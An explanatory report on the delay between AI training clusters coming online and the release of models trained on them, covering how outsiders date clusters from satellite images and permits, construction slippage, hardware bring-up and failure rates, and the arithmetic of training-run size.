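# The delay between an AI training cluster coming online and the release of models trained on it

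## What the delay is and why forecasters measure it

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are sets of specialised chips networked to work together on one training run, in one building or several. After a new cluster switches on, engineers first have to make the hardware reliable, then train a model, refine and test it, and decide when to release it. The release lag is the time from the cluster's first operational date to the public release of the first flagship model that the company substantially trained on it. The first operational date is the earliest date on which outside evidence indicates that part of the cluster is running.

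Forecasters care about this delay because the largest clusters are hard to hide during construction. Satellite images show cleared land, roofs and rows of cooling units, often long before any model trained there is released. If bigger clusters reliably lead to more capable models, and forecasters know the delay even roughly, they can use a construction site as evidence of what AI will be able to do a year or two later.

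### What a cluster is and what it buys

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia, or Google's own equivalent. They sit close together to exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. This power becomes heat, so the sites need large outdoor cooling equipment, which makes them recognizable.

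A data center full of AI chips is not necessarily a training cluster, because training depends on high-bandwidth networking between the chips. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses "GPU cluster" for any large collection of AI chips on one continuous campus, and "AI supercomputer" only for those linked by such networking. The largest site also may not host the largest training run, since a company can split one site among several jobs or join several campuses into one cluster. Epoch AI describes joining campuses as uncommon but already demonstrated below the largest scale.

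Two units recur. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and it lets analysts compare clusters that use different hardware. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. For language models a common approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A bigger budget therefore pays for a larger model, more data, or both.

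The capability gained from more compute can be partly measured. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but across all 809 models compute explains only about a third of the variation. Models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into score.

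The frontier figure is the reason to watch large clusters, but its sample stops in early 2025. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone. Compute still seems to affect what those later stages can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models before and after the later training and finds that the level attainable after it rises consistently with compute, even though larger models often score below smaller ones before it.

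### The stages between power and product

The first step is energization, when the site, or one phase of it, receives power for its computing equipment. The next step is bring-up, which means installing, testing and debugging new hardware until it can sustain a long training run. Training the model may then be delayed because the researchers have not settled its design or because another job is using the chips.

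The main run is usually pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Its duration depends partly on goodput, the share of a cluster's running time that produces useful training progress. A run that would take four months without interruptions takes five at 80% goodput.

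Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor product. Post-training turns it into something people can use, through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The company also tests the model for quality and danger, and builds a working system around it, with an interface, content filters and tools. Even a model that has passed every test may be held back for a while, for commercial reasons or because the company lacks the chips to serve it. Release here means the moment the public can use the model.

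Written as a sum, the release lag is

*L = B + W + P + R + T + H − O*

with *B* for whatever bring-up remains after the first operational date, *W* for the wait, *P* for the pretraining run, *R* for post-training, *T* for testing and integration, and *H* for any hold before release. *O* is the time the other terms count twice because two stages went on at once.

The overlap between stages, *O*, can be large. Bring-up can overlap with pretraining, since a company can train on the first part of a cluster while technicians install the rest. Epoch AI believes that, with engineering effort, developers can also add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run. Post-training and testing overlap because developers typically alternate between them until the results are good enough. Pretraining and post-training are least able to overlap, since most post-training has to follow the pretraining of the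 model it refines. Because of the overlap, an outsider who adds up a typical duration for each stage will tend to overestimate the lag.

### Release lag and warning time

Warning time is a longer interval. It starts when outsiders can first see a cluster under construction and ends at the release of a model trained on it. An invented case shows the difference:

- 1 March 2027: satellite images show cleared land.
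- 1 April 2028: the first phase receives power.
- 1 May 2028: outside evidence indicates that part of the cluster is running.
- 1 July 2028: bring-up of the first phase ends.
- 1 August 2028: pretraining starts.
- 1 November 2028: the last chips join, and the cluster reaches full capacity.
- 1 December 2028: pretraining ends and post-training starts.
- 1 February 2029: testing starts, and employees begin to use an interim version.
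- 1 March 2029: post-training ends.
- 1 April 2029: testing ends, and selected customers get access.
- 1 May 2029: general release.

Bring-up takes two months from the first operational date, the wait one, pretraining four, post-training three, testing two and the hold one. That makes thirteen. February 2029 belongs to both post-training and testing, so one month comes off, and the release lag is twelve months. Warning time adds the fourteen months from cleared land to first operation:

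14 + 12 = 26 months

A forecaster who discovers the site only when it starts running has twelve months' notice of the model's release. Spotting the cleared land gives twenty-six months' notice but requires more guesswork, because construction may slip, the owner may change the plan, and nobody outside the company may know which developer will use the chips.

Construction time varies. Among the thirteen American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power (about enough for a million American homes) ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including some projected times. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Faster construction shortens the warning even if the release lag stays the same.

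Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a slightly different interval from these two, "lead time", which starts when a company plans a project to build a model and ends when it deploys the model. Outsiders can't see the planning, so lead time is usually longer than warning time and less useful to them. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

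### Where the clock starts and stops

The twelve months in the invented case depend on a choice of dates. Other reasonable choices give very different answers for the same cluster and the same model:

| Clock starts at | Internal use (1 Feb 2029) | End of training (1 Mar 2029) | Limited access (1 Apr 2029) | General release (1 May 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First power (1 Apr 2028) | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
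| First operational date (1 May 2028) | 9 months | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| First usable phase (1 July 2028) | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| Full capacity (1 Nov 2028) | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |

Company announcements do not settle the starting date because, as Epoch AI points out, some companies call a site operational when it draws power and others when the computing equipment first comes online. The gap between the first phase and full operation is often longer than in the table. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, puts it at several months to a year for a meaningful fraction of a system in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, and in November 2025 Epoch AI forecast a gap of eighteen months for Microsoft's Fairwater site. The lag measured from full capacity can be negative if a company trains a model on the first phase and releases it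 before the site is finished.

The end date is also ambiguous, because a company can use a model internally well before releasing it to the public. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes the model as available internally for six months before release. Analysts may disagree about whether to count those six months as testing or use.

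Definitions of "internal use" differ. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions of that kind and counts a model as internally deployed only once it carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining core infrastructure. A model that employees can open but that does no such work would count as unreleased, not internally deployed. Under the first definition, the delay until internal use ends when an employee first logs in. It may last weeks longer under the second.

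Some models may never be released, which would leave the delay without a public end date. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described how a company could train a large base model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that customers see. The cluster could then have a large effect on public products even though the model trained on it was unreleased. General release is still the most practical end point for measurement because anyone can check its date, but it comes too late to show when a capability first existed.

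### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that evidence of data center construction predicts jumps in AI capability a year or more ahead. A jump must mean a rise faster than the existing trend, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Construction evidence adds nothing to a forecast that only continues a trend. For example, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and forecasters can extend that trend without satellite images.

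Construction evidence is most useful where it departs from the trend. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend soon afterwards. Someone who accepts the strong form would then expect AI capability to grow more slowly for a while and then rapidly, with both changes delayed by the release lag, though Epoch AI did not draw that conclusion.

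The group comes closest to the strong form in its essay on lead times, where it argues that slower growth in compute will slow AI progress because the two are strongly correlated. That claim is about a rate over several years, not a particular cluster or model. Even over several years, the timing is imprecise. A commenter on Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, partly because companies take time to learn how to operate much larger runs.

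The weak form is that construction bounds how large a training run can be by a given date. It needs only arithmetic:

largest run = peak speed of the cluster × share of that speed achieved × length of the run

Nesov's essay applies this to a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. He put its planned 2026 capacity at 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second and assumed that training would run at 40% of that peak for 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds. The product is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 200 times his estimate for GPT-4.

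The bound can also show that there is room for larger training runs. In late 2025, Epoch AI started from the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents behind Grok 4 and assumed that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year. It estimated that the largest run two years later would use 2.5 million. Fairwater's planned capacity was about twice that, so one site could hold such a run if its owner built it on time and chose to use it that way. The calculation does not imply that anyone will start the run or that the resulting model will be good.

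A company could also exceed this ceiling by linking several campuses, using a site that outsiders have missed, or training for longer. Epoch AI judges runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, but a nine-month run at Abilene would be about 2.6 times the size of the one Nesov assumed, and it would require no new construction visible to satellites.

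## How outsiders date the moment a cluster comes online

Outsiders can't tell from company announcements alone when a release lag begins, so they estimate the date from satellite images, permits and scattered company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to do this.

### From cleared land to a number of chips

The researchers start with a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or an entry in someone else's database. If the lead gives only a rough location, they search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings, and identified them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical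 substation nearby. In December 2026, the group estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel, which are available only sporadically. Permits fill some of the gaps. Backup diesel generators need an air quality permit, and the application often lists their number and size, sometimes with blueprints of the whole site. Owners often size the generators to carry the full load, so their capacity can be used to estimate the site's power, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. Permits also record plans that can change. OpenAI planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 GW but later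 moved that capacity elsewhere, Epoch AI reported in 2026.

Cooling equipment is the best visible measure of power. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

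IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power, with a default of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

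About 80% of the time, the IT power estimate should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 500 MW means roughly 360 to 700 MW. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's cooling model once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans.

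To convert power to computing capacity, the group first divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, to get the number of chips. If the chip type is undisclosed, they infer it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. They then multiply the number of chips by the 8-bit operations each can perform per second, and divide by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100.

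A disclosed chip count allows a more reliable calculation. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, described the site's first cluster in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean server power, and the standard allowance for other IT equipment is 14%:

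210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster had the capacity of 278,000 H100s.

### When a finished building counts as running

Epoch AI records three milestones for each large site. Construction kickoff is the start of visible land clearing or building. Epoch AI may base the first operational date, which starts the release lag, on official documents or on images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. The 1 GW threshold is the date when total facility power first reaches a gigawatt.

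By default, the researchers assume that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, they wait for evidence of it. A first operational date may therefore be an estimate of when the building should have been running rather than an observed date.

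The default of 150 days from complete roof to operation looks short for several recent buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which covers an Indiana site that Anthropic uses, lists one building as roofed by 10 May 2025 and operating on 23 December, 227 days later. Another building there took 178 days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 239 days for Building 4 at OpenAI's Texas site. Five of Meta's weatherproof tents in Ohio had roofs by 18 January 2026 but had to wait for a gas power plant, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that they opened on 30 November, after 316 days. These end dates are estimates, and the roofs may have been complete before the satellite passed over. Even so, the 150-day rule alone would have put these buildings online between one and five and a half months too early.

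Infrared video gives more direct evidence of whether a cluster is running. On 31 August 2026 a drone filmed six of the Prometheus tents and the power plant beside them. Only four of the tents had roof vents bright with heat, which suggests that 67% of the filmed tents were running. The turbines in operation made up 69% of the plant's capacity.

The record for Prometheus also shows that past dates can be revised substantially. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed it as the largest AI data center in the world from 28 May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The current record lists 419,000 for that period, because tents that looked structurally complete were not yet running. An analyst who measured a release lag from the earlier entry would have counted capacity that was not yet online.

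Chips may also arrive after the building is ready. In June 2026, a CoreWeave building in Texas had its roof, cooling and generators in place, yet Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* listed it as having no computing capacity, partly because the company probably still had to install chips. Company statements help but need interpretation. In September, Oracle told investors that it had "delivered" six of Abilene's eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI assumed this meant the chips were installed and ready for use.

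### Why one online date misleads

Large sites open building by building, so an announcement that a site is online may refer to a small part of it. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), Amazon's New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, with seven of its 30 planned buildings running. The dates given for those seven buildings span six months. According to the same article, they were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024, or by about April 2025, while Epoch AI dates them to 23 June 2025.

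Clusters add capacity at different speeds. Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, went from 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024 to 100,000 on 2 September, according to Epoch AI's table. Abilene took thirteen months to go from 127,000 to an estimated 1,019,000. Using a single start date introduces little error for Colossus 1, but at Abilene a model that needed half the site could not have started training until about eight months after the first building opened. A dated series of capacities avoids this problem if the analyst also knows roughly how many chips the model used.

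### The disputed start of Colossus 2

Land clearing for Colossus 2 began around 28 February 2025, next to an existing building. By 8 September the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not fully connected. The turbines looked fully connected on 19 October, and Epoch AI treats that date as when the 110,000-chip cluster came online.

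In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, which his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) was building, had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

The advertised gigawatt corresponded to 550,000 chips, and a company could conceivably count chips it had bought but could not yet cool. SpaceX's own S-1 fits the lower estimate better. It lists the first 110,000 chips, a second cluster of 110,000, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI matches the second cluster to images from April 2026 and dates the expansion to 15 June, which brings the total to at least 440,000 chips five months after the announcement.

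IT power rose from 239 MW in October to 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. The June figure depends heavily on the S-1, because the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power was 0.69 GW in April and 1.32 GW in June, so the site probably passed 1 GW between those dates. Epoch AI's forecast of May falls within that period, and Musk's announcement was roughly three to five months early.

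The permanent power supply would have been a poor guide to when the first cluster came online. Cleanview, which also tracks data centers, says the site's electricity comes from xAI's own generation at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI says the permanent 1.2 GW plant is still under construction, and it received its permit only in March 2026. By Epoch AI's dating, the first cluster had been running for about five months by then.

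The site has kept growing. In August 2026 Epoch AI projected that the next increase would come in February 2027, when a third building would bring IT power to 1,531 MW. In September, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026) reported a plan to connect another 660,000 GB300 chips in a new block, Minihard. At the 2 kilowatts per chip implied by the S-1, those chips alone would need about 1.5 GW of IT power. On 3 November ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that Musk had announced two more buildings in Southaven, both due by the end of the year.

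Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. Epoch AI's latest count is 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so some capacity opened about three months ahead of the August projection. The added capacity may be one of the Southaven buildings. The new total corresponds to roughly 580,000 chips and is the first count to exceed the 550,000 that Musk announced in January.

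For a model trained at Colossus 2, the release lag is eight months longer when counted from the October 2025 start than from the June 2026 expansion.

### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. Its current records give IT power, so the table converts this to facility power using a power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites. For Abilene it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building. The Fayetteville figures come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

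| Site | Forecast | Current record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW on 23 March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW by 15 June 2026, 0.69 GW on 6 April | 2 to 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.76 GW since June 2026, no further growth projected | Missed |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81 GW on 30 November 2026, 1.04 GW projected for July 2027 | 14 months late, if the projection holds |
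| Abilene | July 2026 | 1.18 GW on 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months late |

All five forecasts were too early, by a median of about four months. Some of the results depend on the power usage effectiveness (PUE) used to convert between IT power and total facility power. With a PUE of 1.4, Prometheus would cross the threshold in January 2027, eight months late, while Fayetteville would still fall short at 0.89 GW. New Carlisle exceeded the threshold by less than the uncertainty in its IT power. Abilene's date is also uncertain, because Oracle gave no schedule for the last two buildings and Epoch AI extrapolated from the pace of earlier ones.

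Other forecasts from the same announcement were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is close to the latest count. It expected the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin to come online in March 2026 and later dated it to 16 April. The expected date for full operation there has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

A forecaster could correct for this record by adding a few months to each projected date. But five sites are a small sample, and they were competing for the same turbines, transformers and electricians in the same year.

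### How often construction slips

The broadest public evidence on delays is an April 2026 *Financial Times* report that almost 40% of American data center projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The newspaper used satellite images from SynMax, a geospatial data company, to measure each project's progress in clearing land and laying foundations. According to Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026), the newspaper then compared that progress with public statements and permits compiled by the research group IIR Energy. The 40% is therefore a prediction based on visible progress, made with more than eight months of the year left.

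Delfineo (2026) lists shortages of electricians, pipefitters, gas turbines and transformers among the reported causes of delays, as well as strained grids, slow permits and local opposition. SynMax estimated that more than 60% of projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that the companies denied being behind schedule.

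SynMax has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a tracking platform, Vulcan, on the argument that developers' dates are unreliable. SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing data center model, disputes claims of mass delay. It agrees that some projects have slipped badly, including an Oracle site that it now expects in 2029, but it found others on time. It also predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would reach 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. The prediction matches CoreWeave's own guidance, so it is weak evidence that the schedule will hold.

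A third data firm, Sightline Climate, reached a conclusion closer to SynMax's. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year, while 5 GW was being built. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025, so total capacity can grow rapidly even when many projects are late.

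Figures for delays that have already happened are scarcer. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* goes back to a list from 8 September 2025 of 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that IIR Energy expected online by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW arrived on time. SynMax published average shifts for groups of projects, with no percentiles:

- 106 days for 39 projects whose reported date fell between SynMax's earliest and median forecasts.
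- 192 days for 100 projects whose reported date came before its median forecast.
- 282 days for 12 projects whose reported date came before the earliest completion that SynMax considered possible. Eleven of the 12 were late.

The groups overlap and leave out projects with more cautious dates, so they can't be used to calculate an average for all 168. The projects averaged about 65 MW, far smaller than the sites that hold the largest training clusters. SynMax forecasts when construction will end, and the chips may not be running by then.

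About 10 GW came online by June 2026, close to the September list's total, but roughly half of it came from projects that were not on the list.

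## From first power to a finished model

A cluster that has just come online can rarely sustain a long training run, because the chips have to work in sync. At each step, every chip processes its share of the data, the chips pool their results, and the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters. If one chip stops, the others wait. Rabinovitsj warns in *Resilient AI*, a Meta presentation, that a single failed GPU can halt an entire run. Meta (2024) also calls hosts (the servers that hold the chips) "extremely damaging" if they run even a bit slower than the rest, since many jobs need all hosts to stay synchronized.

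### Finding the weak parts

Bring-up is therefore largely a search for bad hardware. Technicians begin with burn-in, running new machines at full load so that parts likely to fail early do so before the real work starts. Testing one rack at a time misses many failures. Vashishtha (2026), who has experience updating tens of thousands of AI chips, writes in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* that many important failures appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of sustained work.

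The symptoms can also suggest the wrong cause. A marginal cable can look like a software hang, and a dip in power can look like a failing chip. Meta (2025) adds that AI chips provide limited data about their condition and that complex networks lead engineers to blame the wrong component.

Many of the fixes come as new firmware, the software built into the hardware, and a fix helps only once every affected machine has it. Vashishtha's team first tests each release by switching test machines to the new version and back 20 times in four days, then takes another two weeks to install it across the fleet. A new cluster with no other users may allow a faster schedule, but a few rounds of updates could still take a month or two.

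New firmware can also cause problems. One update lowered the power limit of each chip to keep full racks within their power budget. Every component test passed, but a standard training benchmark ran 5% slower. The firmware team had expected the slowdown but hadn't told the performance testers. Going back to the previous version took three days. If nobody had noticed, the update would have added about six days to a four-month run.

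Some maintenance can continue while models train. In 2024, Meta was updating more than 50 components in its training clusters. It took a few servers out of service at a time and applied all the waiting updates before returning the servers to use, so nearly all of its capacity stayed available.

Engineers also have to manage the cluster's power. When tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together, their electricity demand can suddenly change by tens of megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles power at a 150 MW data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. Planning starts 6 to 12 months before a new chip is generally available, and engineers tune the power settings again after installing it. The planning happens before the cluster is online, so only the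 tuning can add to the release lag, and only if training has not already begun.

### How often a large run stops

Burn-in does not remove every weak part, so developers prepare for failures during the run. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the operators replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing any work done since it was saved. Frequent checkpoints reduce that loss, but saving them takes time.

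Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3, one of its earlier models. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. The other 419 came about once every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the reliability of supercomputers, lists the most common causes:

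| Cause | Unplanned interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |

Perfect GPUs and GPU memory would still have left 199 unplanned interruptions. Despite all the stops, the job was up 90% of the time.

Larger runs stop more often because they contain more parts that can fail. If any failure stops the job and every GPU brings the same risk, then

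time between interruptions = GPU-hours between interruptions ÷ number of GPUs

Meta used a more elaborate model in a 2024 study of its research clusters, but Lockwood, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, remarks that it amounts to treating the cluster as machines in series, like links in a chain. The study's figures only partly fit the simple formula. *Fault-tolerant training*, an article by the cloud company Nebius, gives them as 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 GPUs, 1.8 hours on 16,384 and 14 minutes on 131,072. With eight times as many GPUs, from 16,384 to 131,072, the time falls about eightfold, as the formula predicts. But the formula also predicts about 29 hours for 1,024 GPUs, far more than the 7.9 reported.

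For Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs over 54 days make 21.2 million GPU-hours. Divided by 466, that gives about 45,600 GPU-hours between interruptions.

### The first year of Prometheus

Interruptions can be far more frequent than that in the early months of a new chip generation. Prometheus, Meta's large cluster in Ohio, had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs during the first phase of deployment, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). Almost any fault that forces the job back to a checkpoint counts as an interruption, even if no GPU has failed. Since 8,000 GPUs provide 192,000 GPU-hours a day, this is about one interruption every 192 GPU-hours.

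Over the following year Meta cut the number by 99%, to about 11 a day. *Inside Prometheus*, by Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the training of Muse Wonder, Meta's new frontier model. Firmware fixes and other changes later raised this to more than 54,000. The goal is 100,000, or about two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs.

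On 100,000 GPUs, 47,000 GPU-hours is 0.47 hours, so the run would stop about every 28 minutes. The same division for other cluster sizes gives:

| GPUs in the run | First deployment (192 GPU-hours) | Muse Wonder (47,000) | After later fixes (54,000) | Meta's goal (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 86 seconds | 5.9 hours | 6.8 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 seconds | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 1 hour |
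| 1,000,000 | under 1 second | 2.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two interruption rates for Prometheus do not agree. Eleven interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs is one every 17,500 GPU-hours, but the other figure is one every 47,000. The two figures may come from different dates, or Meta may have counted all jobs in one and only the Muse Wonder runs in the other.

Taken at face value, 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption is very close to Llama 3's 45,600, so after roughly a year of work Meta had made its new chips about as reliable as H100s had been in the Llama 3 run. Because each GB200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, the new cluster still completed far more computation between interruptions.

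Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pretraining, which is hard to achieve when failures are frequent. Vashishtha gives a rough calculation for a job that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An average failure destroys 15 minutes of work, and finding the fault, replacing the machine and restarting take another 15. The job therefore loses half an hour in every three hours, or a sixth of its time. If the same job failed every 28 minutes, it would never reach a checkpoint and would make no progress. A job that failed that often could lose at most about four minutes per interruption and still reach 85% goodput.

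To limit the disruption from failures, Meta runs only 64 GPUs in each group of 72 and keeps the other eight as spares that can take over immediately, according to ServerNews. Meta also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so if a failure forces one copy to repeat a step, the others continue.

Outsiders who estimate computing capacity by counting chips can overestimate how much is in use because of these spares. Epoch AI recorded 419,000 H100-equivalents at Prometheus, but about 372,000 would be in active use if Meta kept eight of every 72 chips as spares.

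Interruptions delay a release less than their frequency suggests. At 85% goodput, they add about three weeks to a run that needs four months of useful work. Comparing goodput across companies is risky because the definition varies. In its 2024 study, Meta used the term for the overall utilization of a cluster, which, as Lockwood points out, differs from the usual meaning.

### Why new chips take longer than more of the old ones

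An owner who adds more H100s to an H100 cluster already knows how they tend to fail and has firmware that works. Interruptions increase roughly in proportion to the number of chips. A new generation of chips can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Rabinovitsj says Meta saw more early failures because it adopted new hardware early.

The largest change at Prometheus was in the links between chips. H100 servers use NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, to join eight GPUs over short distances. The newer systems join 72 and need longer connections. ServerNews reports that with more than 600,000 of these connections, even a slight loss of signal quality made links drop and recover often. At first, one failed GPU could interrupt training across its whole rack. Meta responded with continuous monitoring and with stress tests that find unreliable links before a system goes into service.

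NVIDIA says that it and OpenAI jointly brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in these 72-GPU systems, and that the cluster then completed several large training runs. Later buyers of the same hardware can start with whatever firmware fixes came out of that work. All else being equal, the first large cluster of a new hardware generation should therefore have a longer release lag than the second.

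Bring-up has no natural end, because the reliability a run needs depends on its size. Rearranging the earlier arithmetic gives

GPU-hours needed between interruptions = number of GPUs × hours lost per interruption ÷ share of time the developer can afford to lose

Suppose each interruption loses five minutes of training and the developer accepts losing 20% of its training time. A run can then be interrupted about 58 times a day. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs needs about 42,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, close to what Meta achieved with Muse Wonder, while a run on 8,000 GPUs needs only about 3,300. So a new cluster can train small models and run experiments well before it can support the large run that justified building it.

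### How long the run takes

Once the hardware is stable enough, the length of a run follows from the same arithmetic that bounds its size, written in terms of individual chips:

*C = N × s × u × t*

Here *C* is the total compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each chip, *u* the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilization) and *t* the time in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Four months are about 1.05 × 10⁷ seconds, so 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization give

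10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.05 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the 40% applies only while the run is making progress, goodput of 85% reduces the total to about 3.6 × 10²⁶.

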